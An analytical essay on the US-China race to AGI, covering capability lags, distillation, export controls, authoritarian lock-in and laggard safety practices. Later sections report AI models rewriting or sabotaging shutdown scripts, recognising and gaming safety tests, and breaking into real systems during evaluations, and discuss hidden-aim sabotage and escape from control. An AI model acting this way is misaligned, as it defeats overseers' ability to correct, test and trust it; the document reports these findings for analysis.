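The political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees that inventing something first is overrated, but he thinks technology does change the balance of power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied three industrial revolutions and found that the advantage went to countries that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy.

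During the first of these revolutions, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could install machines and adapt them to different trades. Before the First World War, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools from one industry to the next and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to use them. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to the wider use of computers across the American economy.

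A country could therefore come second in building AGI and still gain more power from it. Chinese policy seems better suited to this kind of contest than to a race for AGI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care and government, and that AGI is not their goal.

Ding's evidence comes from three cases that each took decades. If adoption was slow in all three because few people had the right skills, AGI could remove that obstacle by doing almost any skilled work itself. A leader with millions of copies of such a system might then adopt its own invention faster than any laggard could. But the leader would still have to build the factories and power stations, and a laggard that could pay to use the same AI would get the same help.

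### How many months China is behind

Companies overtake one another fairly often. Google was behind when ChatGPT came out, but in November 2025 it released a model that beat OpenAI's newest one on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. The index combines the results of many tests into one score. The order of countries has been more stable. An American model led the index at every point from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and never less than four months or more than 14.

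For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and works out how long ago an American model first beat it. This lag grows by a day for each day without a better Chinese model and drops suddenly when one arrives. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

Other methods give different estimates of the lag from the same scores. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and another that scores 110 in June, and the laggard releases one that scores 108 in September. The laggard is eight months behind if compared with the January model and three months behind if compared with the June model. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 108 in May, which gives a lag of four months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth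 curves for this reason.

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. In spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It then tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyberattack skills it matched an American model from February, a lag of four months.

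CAISI uses a statistical method that also appears in the scoring of school exams. From the pattern of which models solve which tasks, it estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is, so that models can share one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests. The choice of tests still matters a great deal, as some of the percentage scores show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
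|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Moving programs to another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting browser vulnerabilities | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The mathematics tests on which China appears to have caught up are too easy to separate the best models, and a developer can prepare a model for public tests. CAISI wrote the program-moving test itself and has kept it private. Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's test it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

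The lag may also be longer on long tasks than on short ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short cyber tasks, it did as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but AGI, by definition, has to handle long tasks.

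A lag of a few months can coincide with a large gap in capability. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on building software exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

According to Caixin Global (2026), the Stanford AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, which supports the idea that they are nearly equal. Earlier editions took this comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On a scale of that kind, where top models score about 1,500, a 2.7% difference is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That preference has little bearing on whether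 a model could run a research project, and nobody can convert the 2.7% into a lead in months without more information.

Bloomberg Intelligence, which uses another percentage measure, put the gap at 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. Two respectable measures of the same gap therefore differed by a factor of about five early in the year. The Bloomberg figures come from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in China Daily, a state newspaper. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months.

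The newest reports don't agree either. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American one within 93 days. But the best American models were still 11 to 12 points ahead of it on a separate index, so the 93-day figure doesn't measure how far it trails the frontier.

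All of these estimates concern models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), has warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, as eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports. Chinese developers have published many of their most capable systems. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company publishes its model immediately, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Tang has some reason to stress American strength, since his company competes for money and chips, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

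### How followers close the gap

A developer that has fallen behind can get some of what it needs from published research. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1 in a January 2025 paper. Even when a company publishes no details, competitors can learn from its product that something is possible, which saves them from exploring dead ends.

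A laggard can also start from an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open, a country with no AI laboratory can use systems about as good as China's if it has the chips to run them.

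The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's best model gained about 40 points between October 2024 and November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. A country two years behind would now have AI that is much more than "slightly worse".

Distillation is the most disputed method. A developer sends a large number of questions to a competitor's stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs far less than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones.

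On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

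Neither side is neutral, and test results don't settle the matter. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at cyberattacks. This is plausible, because American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their models' answers would have fewer such answers to learn from. Yet GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber skills than overall, which is the opposite of what we would expect if this theory were right.

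Distillation is also limited to models that the laggard can access, so it cannot copy a system that the leader keeps to itself.

A laggard could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. The weights of even the largest model are a computer file, and a laggard with a copy would have caught up on that model. It would still need chips to run the model, and would have to steal again or do its own research to keep up with the next one. Thieves can also take knowledge about hardware. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology to benefit Chinese firms.

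Knowledge spreads legally when researchers change jobs. The United States has gained the most from this in the past, but Fortune (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Arrivals still outnumber departures. China trains many researchers at home, so it depends less than it once did on persuading those abroad to return.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying, returning staff and the use of American models. The purpose is to work out how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If the American part is large, Chinese progress would slow too, because there would be less to copy. If Chinese developers could do nearly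 as well alone, they would soon be in front.

### Chips and export controls

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Bogaart and her colleagues at Epoch AI report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

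Much of this difference is deliberate. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has both tightened and relaxed the rules since. China makes its own AI chips, but its manufacturers can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. According to Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy quoted in China Daily, domestic chips also often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

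Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. TIME points out that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, so it could quickly put a larger supply of chips to use.

China is only months behind the United States, which is odd given how much less computing power it has. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, a seven-month lag amounts to about a fourfold difference in effective compute. The difference in spending is far larger. This is partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train the next model. The rest of the explanation is presumably good engineering and the copying that American officials complain about.

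China's lag of months is poor evidence about whether export controls work, because without them China might be level or ahead. The controls also take effect slowly, since chips bought before a ban keep working for years. If chip limits and the campaign against distillation together work as well as their supporters hope, the lag should grow during 2027.

### What a steady lag says about the time after AGI

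Between 2023 and 2025, American developers went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 without ever getting much more than a year ahead of Chinese developers. Anyone who expects the first AGI to remain unmatched for many years has to explain why the lead would grow.

The leader might stop selling access to its best model. Companies now earn money by releasing their best models, which lets competitors study and distil them. A company with AGI might earn more, or be safer, by keeping the system private and using it for research, and a government might order it to do so. Laggards would then have to rely on theft, public research and their own work, and we can't infer from past gaps how well they would do.

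Chips could also become more important. Today a country that is behind can concentrate its limited supply on training one good model. Once AI systems do the research, the number of chips determines how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do. If two countries had the same model but one had seven times as much computing power, that country would progress faster, though much less than seven times as fast, because extra researchers get in each other's way.

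Even if nothing of this kind happens and the lag stays at seven months, a tenfold increase in the pace of AI progress would make that lag equivalent to almost six years at today's pace. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But the United States spent those years producing bombs it already knew how to make, whereas a leader in AI would have just seven calendar months to turn its discoveries into weapons or industrial power.

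## How bad a rival's victory would be

If a leader turns a few months' head start into factories or weapons, the effect on everyone else depends on how it uses them. People who argue for racing assume that a rival would do something disastrous.

People who warn about a rival winning the race to AGI may have one of three outcomes in mind. The rival could become richer and more influential, use military force to coerce other countries, or rule the whole world permanently. Ruling the world would require a far larger lead than gaining influence would, and there is far less evidence about it.

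### Influence, coercion and world rule

In the darker of its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic mostly describes China gaining influence, and does not describe it conquering anyone. In this scenario, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, which gives the Chinese government a hold over those markets. Chinese military hackers have also broken into more of the world's infrastructure and could disrupt essential services.

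China has already used trade to punish other governments. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name in 2021, Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. China bought only about 1% of Lithuania's exports, and Lithuania kept its elected government and its alliances. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on Chinese AGI would have much more to lose, but it could change suppliers if someone else sold AI that was nearly as good.

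Military coercion would be worse. The main reason to doubt it would happen is Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons would still protect the countries that have them. Amodei is less confident of this in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that a nuclear response never seems appropriate.

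Amodei admits that this may all be infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. He also argues that a country can defend itself only if it has comparably powerful AI. A country a few months behind might have such AI, unless those months fell during an intelligence explosion.

Whether China would want to coerce anyone is a separate question. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that Americans should ask whether China is aggressive beyond its borders. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It acknowledges only one overseas military base, in Djibouti, and has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. But it claims Taiwan, where 23 million people govern themselves, and it has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea.

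If a country has lacked the power to conquer, its peaceful record is weak evidence of how it would use that power. In 1895 the United States had a tiny army and few possessions overseas. Within five years it had taken the Philippines from Spain and was fighting a war to keep them.

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that Xi Jinping sincerely wants to unite China with Taiwan, but not enough to take a very large risk. Otherwise, Shih said, Xi would have tried already. Russia's failure to conquer Ukraine quickly has probably made Xi more careful. But a large Chinese lead in AI could make invading Taiwan look much less risky, so Taiwan could lose its freedom even if the United States lost only influence.

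Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how the first project to build superintelligence might come to rule the world. If nobody stopped it quickly, the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed.

Alvin Wang Graylin, of the Asia Society, thinks stories of the winner taking over the world confuse intelligence with omnipotence. He told James Lindsay, in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that someone with an IQ of a million stuck in a room watching game shows would know very little about the world. Breakthroughs require experiments, which take time and equipment. This is a good reason to expect a slower takeover, but a leading state would have plenty of laboratories. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so the case for such a takeover is almost entirely theoretical.

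### Repression without people

The evidence is better on what AI could do inside a dictatorship. Dictatorships have fallen partly because they relied on human enforcers, a reliance Anthropic fears AI could end. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 citizens. Yet when 70,000 people marched through Leipzig that October, the security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

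Sometimes too few people refuse to obey. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party jailed him and found other commanders, whose soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

Armed drones wouldn't refuse orders unless someone had built them to. Amodei imagines millions or billions of them, enough to follow every citizen. AI could also read all of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including those who have never said so openly. A personal AI assistant with years of information about someone could gradually change their opinions.

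Some of the repression that a rival's victory could bring already exists. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities use facial recognition and biometric data to watch the Uyghurs on a scale that human officers could not manage alone. It adds that China has sold such technology to autocrats elsewhere.

The greater fear is that nobody could ever reform a government of this kind. Taiwan was a one-party dictatorship under martial law until 1987 and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. If the old regime could have identified every dissident in advance, the opposition that pushed for those changes might never have formed. Taiwan also shares much of its culture with the mainland, which suggests that the danger lies in the system of government rather than in Chinese values.

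Permanent authoritarian rule backed by AI is usually called authoritarian lock-in, and its permanence is the hardest part to establish. A ruler with AI could still choose reform, and having AI would not settle who controls it after the ruler dies. Shih told Patel that Xi had no succession plan. Shih expected the next transfer of power to be more brutal than the one after Mao's death. A fight between factions could bring down the regime, although a ruler might try to prevent one by building AI systems that would keep enforcing the same rules after the ruler's death.

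The Chinese Communist Party could also lock in its rule at home without winning the race. Amodei himself warns that the world could split into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no power can defeat the others but each represses its own population. If the United States built AGI in January and China followed in August, the party could start automating repression that month. An American win would help the Chinese people only if the United States then kept AGI from China or changed China's government.

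Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to contain autocracies, and to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also mentions a possible stronger view, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this could reasonably conclude that coming second would mean losing power, so Beijing has its own reason to think defeat would be a catastrophe.

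### Who would stop a rogue system

The party's determination to keep power might make it quicker to stop an AI system that nobody controls. Shih told Patel that Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees this area, said at Davos that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih thinks the party fears that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, will use AI to seize power from it. He expects it to place people who can stop AI systems in every agency and company that uses them. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek can already shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

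Anyone who fears rogue AI more than dictatorship might reach the uncomfortable conclusion that an authoritarian government would be better placed to stop it. A democratic government may hesitate to interfere with a private company until the public is alarmed, which could be too late, while a paranoid government that already has its own people inside the company could act within hours.

China does supervise its developers closely in some ways. Graylin told Lindsay that the Cyberspace Administration of China had checked 700 or 800 models before release, and that Chinese laboratories are liable for harm that their AI causes. But China's 2023 generative AI rules cover services for the public. They exempt systems that a company uses only internally, which would probably include a system that designs its own successor.

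It is also unclear whether the person able to shut down an AI system would know when to do it. Shih's example of a reason to do so was AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the party has banned, faster than the censors could remove it. A system hiding its aims would have no reason to spread such material. An official looking for subversive content could easily miss sabotage in research code. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

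An engineer in China who noticed a problem with an AI system might keep quiet for fear of punishment. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about a new virus. An American engineer could at least take a similar warning to a newspaper.

Even a warning that reaches the top may not be enough. Shih said that during the pandemic the government knew from its experts that the American mRNA vaccines were better, but sold only Chinese ones to protect its own drug companies. If the leading AI project became equally important to the party, party leaders might overrule their safety experts in the same way. Shih gives good reasons to think that the party wants an off switch and probably has one, but these are much weaker reasons to think that it would use the switch in time.

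### Power inside the winning state

So far this section has compared a Chinese dictatorship with an American democracy, but AGI could change the American government too. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he fears might use AI to seize power, and democracies with advanced AI second. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third and AI companies fourth, though he admits that it is awkward to say this about AI companies as the head of one.

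Amodei worries about democracies for the same reason he worries about dictatorships. Today, a president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many would refuse. If a handful of people could command an army of drones, the president would need only those few. He therefore wants to ban governments from using mass surveillance and mass propaganda on their own people, and to have more than one branch of government oversee autonomous weapons.

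A small group that used AI to take over a country could also lose that power to the AI, if the AI had aims of its own. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI with the seizure of power, and could not easily have other people check it, since they would be trying to do without them.

The two countries still have very different political systems. In China one party already controls the army, the courts and the press. In the United States anyone seeking that much control would have to overcome elections, independent judges, state governments and several competing companies. An American victory is therefore less likely to end in dictatorship, at least for Americans. The safeguards that protect Americans from their own government would do much less to protect people in Brazil or Nigeria, who don't vote in American elections.

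### A rival that only trades

Suppose that China reaches AGI six months before the United States, takes no territory, and sells AI services to anyone who will pay. American AI companies lose customers, and some go bankrupt. By the time the United States reaches AGI, China has something better. This is a setback for Americans, but several other things would have to happen for it to become a catastrophe.

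China's lead would have to grow, and trade makes that harder. Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow all the others depends on that country keeping its technology at home, but this rival exports it. China might avoid the problem if its AI refused to help foreign companies copy Chinese products, or if it used its profits to buy foreign factories. Forethought raises both possibilities for an American leader but is unsure whether they would work.

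Forethought also considers expansion into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could build an economy far larger than any other without taking anyone's territory. Forethought is unsure whether a country with, say, 60% of the world's output could claim nearly all of the resources in space or only about 60%.

The United States would also have to respond too late or not at all. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains far more from acting while the gap is small. If the leader is pulling ahead by reinvesting its profits, the follower can delay or prevent this. If the leader's AI is rapidly improving itself, the follower can do little once the process is under way.

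Finally, China would have to stop being content with trade. That possibility is the best reason to fear even a rival that behaves well, because its next leader may want something else, and by then nobody may be able to hold the country to its promises. The same is true of the United States. But if the country in second place has stayed only six months behind, or has caught up, it can still resist when the winner's intentions change. The outcome becomes catastrophic only if the winner's lead compounds and someone later abuses it.

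### Losing compared with extinction

Whether it makes sense to accept a higher risk of an accident to avoid losing the race depends on how bad an accident and a loss would each be. The worst accident would cause human extinction. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which people survive and can still change their governments has a value of 100. If the future after losing has a value of L, then losing is (100 − L)/100 times as bad as extinction. The values below are only illustrations.

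| What follows from losing | L | How bad, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of markets and influence | 99 | 1% |
| A permanent dictatorship in which most people live well | 80 | 20% |
| A permanent dictatorship that forgoes most of what the future could have been | 20 | 80% |
| Permanent misery | −50 | 150% |

The two middle rows could describe the same dictatorship. Its subjects might be healthy and rich, since AGI could produce plenty of everything. A government that nobody could overthrow might even allow more personal freedom than China does now, because protests would no longer threaten it. This is an optimistic guess, because secure dictatorships have seldom relaxed much, and free speech is worth less when it cannot change anything. Still, ordinary life could be much better than the word "catastrophe" suggests.

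The loss looks much larger if you consider what people might otherwise have achieved. Campaigners against slavery and for women's right to vote eventually won because they could argue with those in power. A regime that permanently prevented such arguments would preserve any moral mistakes it had made, possibly for billions of years and across many planets. Readers who care mostly about people alive today will choose a figure nearer 20%, since most of those people would survive a dictatorship and none would survive extinction, while readers who care mostly about the distant future may choose 80% or more.

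These percentages measure how bad each outcome would be if it happened, but losing a race could lead to any of them. If there is a 5% chance that losing leads to the dictatorship in the third row, and otherwise the runner-up loses only markets and influence, then losing is on average about 5% as bad as extinction. If the chance is 50%, losing is about 40% as bad.

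## What happens when the laggard builds AGI too

A country or company that loses the race to AGI can keep working on it, and if recent lags are a guide, it would have its own AGI within a year. The leader would then face a second AGI that it does not control. Some people fear this because the laggard may have cut corners, or because it may pass dangerous abilities on to criminals and terrorists. Others worry more about the months before the laggard succeeds, when either side might attack.

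### Whether laggards are less careful

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, such as which dangerous abilities a company tests for and how it treats whistleblowers. The index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026. In the table, scores run from 0 to 4.3, and "existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of very capable AI.

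| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

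The companies with the strongest models got the three highest grades, so the leaders seem more careful. Nationality explains less, since xAI and Mistral scored below two of the three Chinese companies. Even the leaders did badly on the part of the assessment that matters most for AGI.

The reviewers faulted Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for publishing no safety framework and for leaving the gravest risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity". Some of this may be secrecy rather than carelessness. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that publishes nothing tests thoroughly or not at all, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered the institute's survey.

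A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), has the same limitation. The firm looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. Many of the models were presumably minor versions that hardly needed a full report, and the count includes no American companies for comparison.

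Chinese practice has changed since then. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that in the autumn Tencent published outside evaluations of severe risks with its Hy4 model, Moonshot weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its flagship model closed.

On December 3 DeepSeek published a summary of its own risk policy. According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek puts a new model into one of three tiers:

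- **L1:** weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes its safety tests.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best open-weight model, but weaker than the best closed ones. Publication needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3:** as strong as the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient safety margin.

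These tiers compare a model with its competitors. If another company published a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek would fall into the lowest tier, although it would still have to pass the tests. This makes some sense, because a second such model adds little danger once the first is public. But if every laggard used the same rule, the least careful of them would set the standard for the rest.

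The policy came about a week after a worrying test result from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% matters more for an open-weight model, because the guardrails run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the download. The result doesn't show that laggards build worse systems than leaders, because in 2025 the American group Palisade Research caught OpenAI's o3 sabotaging a shutdown script too.

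Passing a safety test also means less than it used to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the company Neo Research found Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be dangerous, whoever built it.

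The most serious incidents of the summer involved the leaders' models. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR described in August. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and Meta and Google had confirmed that their models had done similar things.

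The leaders aren't necessarily more reckless. Their models are better at breaking into systems, and a Chinese company might not tell anyone if its model broke into one. But the companies with the best grades still had serious failures, and whoever builds AGI first won't be able to learn from anyone else's mistakes.

A laggard will build AGI too, and it could learn from the leader's mistakes, provided that the leader publishes what went wrong and people survive the first accident. Boeing learned this way from the first jet airliner, the British Comet, which entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954 because of metal fatigue, and the people who designed Boeing's 707, which entered service in 1958, knew why the Comets had failed.

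Even a careful laggard adds some accident risk, unless the leader's AGI can keep the laggard's from doing much harm. Suppose the leader's AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the laggard's has a 10% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. If both developers rely on the same flawed methods, so that the leader's system fails only where the laggard's would too, the chance is 10%, which is still twice the risk from the leader's AGI alone.

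### Whether an earlier AGI can protect against a later one

The offence-defence balance describes whether defenders can keep up with attackers at a reasonable cost. A leader with stronger systems has an advantage wherever the better system usually wins. But some attacks need only a certain level of skill, and a laggard that reaches this level is dangerous no matter how far ahead the leader is.

The leader's head start should help a great deal in defending against cyberattacks. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and once a software company has fixed one, it can send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. If defenders get such a model first, they can fix their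 software before a laggard's model finds the same flaws.

The time owners have to repair vulnerable computers depends on the lag, which CAISI put at four months for the cyber skills of GLM-5.2. If owners repaired half of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, one in four would still be open to attack after two months, and one in 16 after four. Old hospital scanners and factory controllers that nobody updates would stay vulnerable much longer.

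A laggard's AGI that escaped human control would be harder to deal with than a criminal using a chatbot. It could keep looking for new flaws, and it could hide on computers in countries that would never let the leader's AI inspect their networks. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects AGI to make people better at both finding and fixing flaws, and is unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

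Biological weapons are much harder to defend against. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. The delay came from trials, factories and distribution. A leader's AGI might design a vaccine in minutes, but the leader would still have to wait for all three. The laggard's AGI only has to be good enough to help someone make one pathogen that spreads.

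Fearon considers this kind of danger more likely than conquest by the first country to get AGI. States have reasons not to use biological weapons, including the risks of retaliation and of infecting their own people, but a terrorist may not care about these. Fearon writes that if anyone could design and release a deadly pathogen with AGI, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try.

A biological attack takes more than knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it harmed nobody, because it had used a strain meant for vaccines. An AGI could have pointed out that mistake. It would have been less help with producing and spreading large amounts of anthrax, but a contagious pathogen would spread from person to person. Fearon cites a review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design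 an effective pandemic pathogen.

The leader could prepare for any pathogen by stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. A lead of a few months is enough to write the screening rules but not to refit every school and hospital.

Much of this danger depends on who can use the laggard's system. If a government keeps its AGI to itself, one more state might misuse it, whereas a company that publishes the weights gives the same abilities to anyone with enough chips. The fifth developer to build AGI could therefore do more harm than the second, if it is the first to publish. To rule this out, the leader would have to stop every laggard permanently, and might consider using force.

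### Attacks before the second AGI arrives

A preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. A laggard might attack to avoid domination, or a leader might attack to stay the only AGI power. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination.

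Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more than what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that AGI would not cancel out nuclear weapons, a government that believed otherwise might attack. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, Brakel (2024) predicted that China and Russia would probably strike first rather than let the United States become "the forever hegemon". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war is especially plausible if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination.

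A frightened laggard could also rush its own system into use. The Lowy Institute commentary predicts that governments will launch "an unfinished, unsafe AGI system" to stop a rival from deploying first. That would add the risk of an accident to that of war.

Mueller gives a good reason to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then steal the results and make better use of them. Bombing the laboratories would destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company. The evidence so far fits Mueller's argument better than Brakel's prediction, since the best-documented Chinese response to American progress has been distillation.

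Governments seem to have been wary of bombing a nuclear power's laboratories. Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons when foreign aircraft bombed their nuclear sites. But in June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. A government might conclude that it could make a limited attack on a nuclear power without provoking a nuclear strike.

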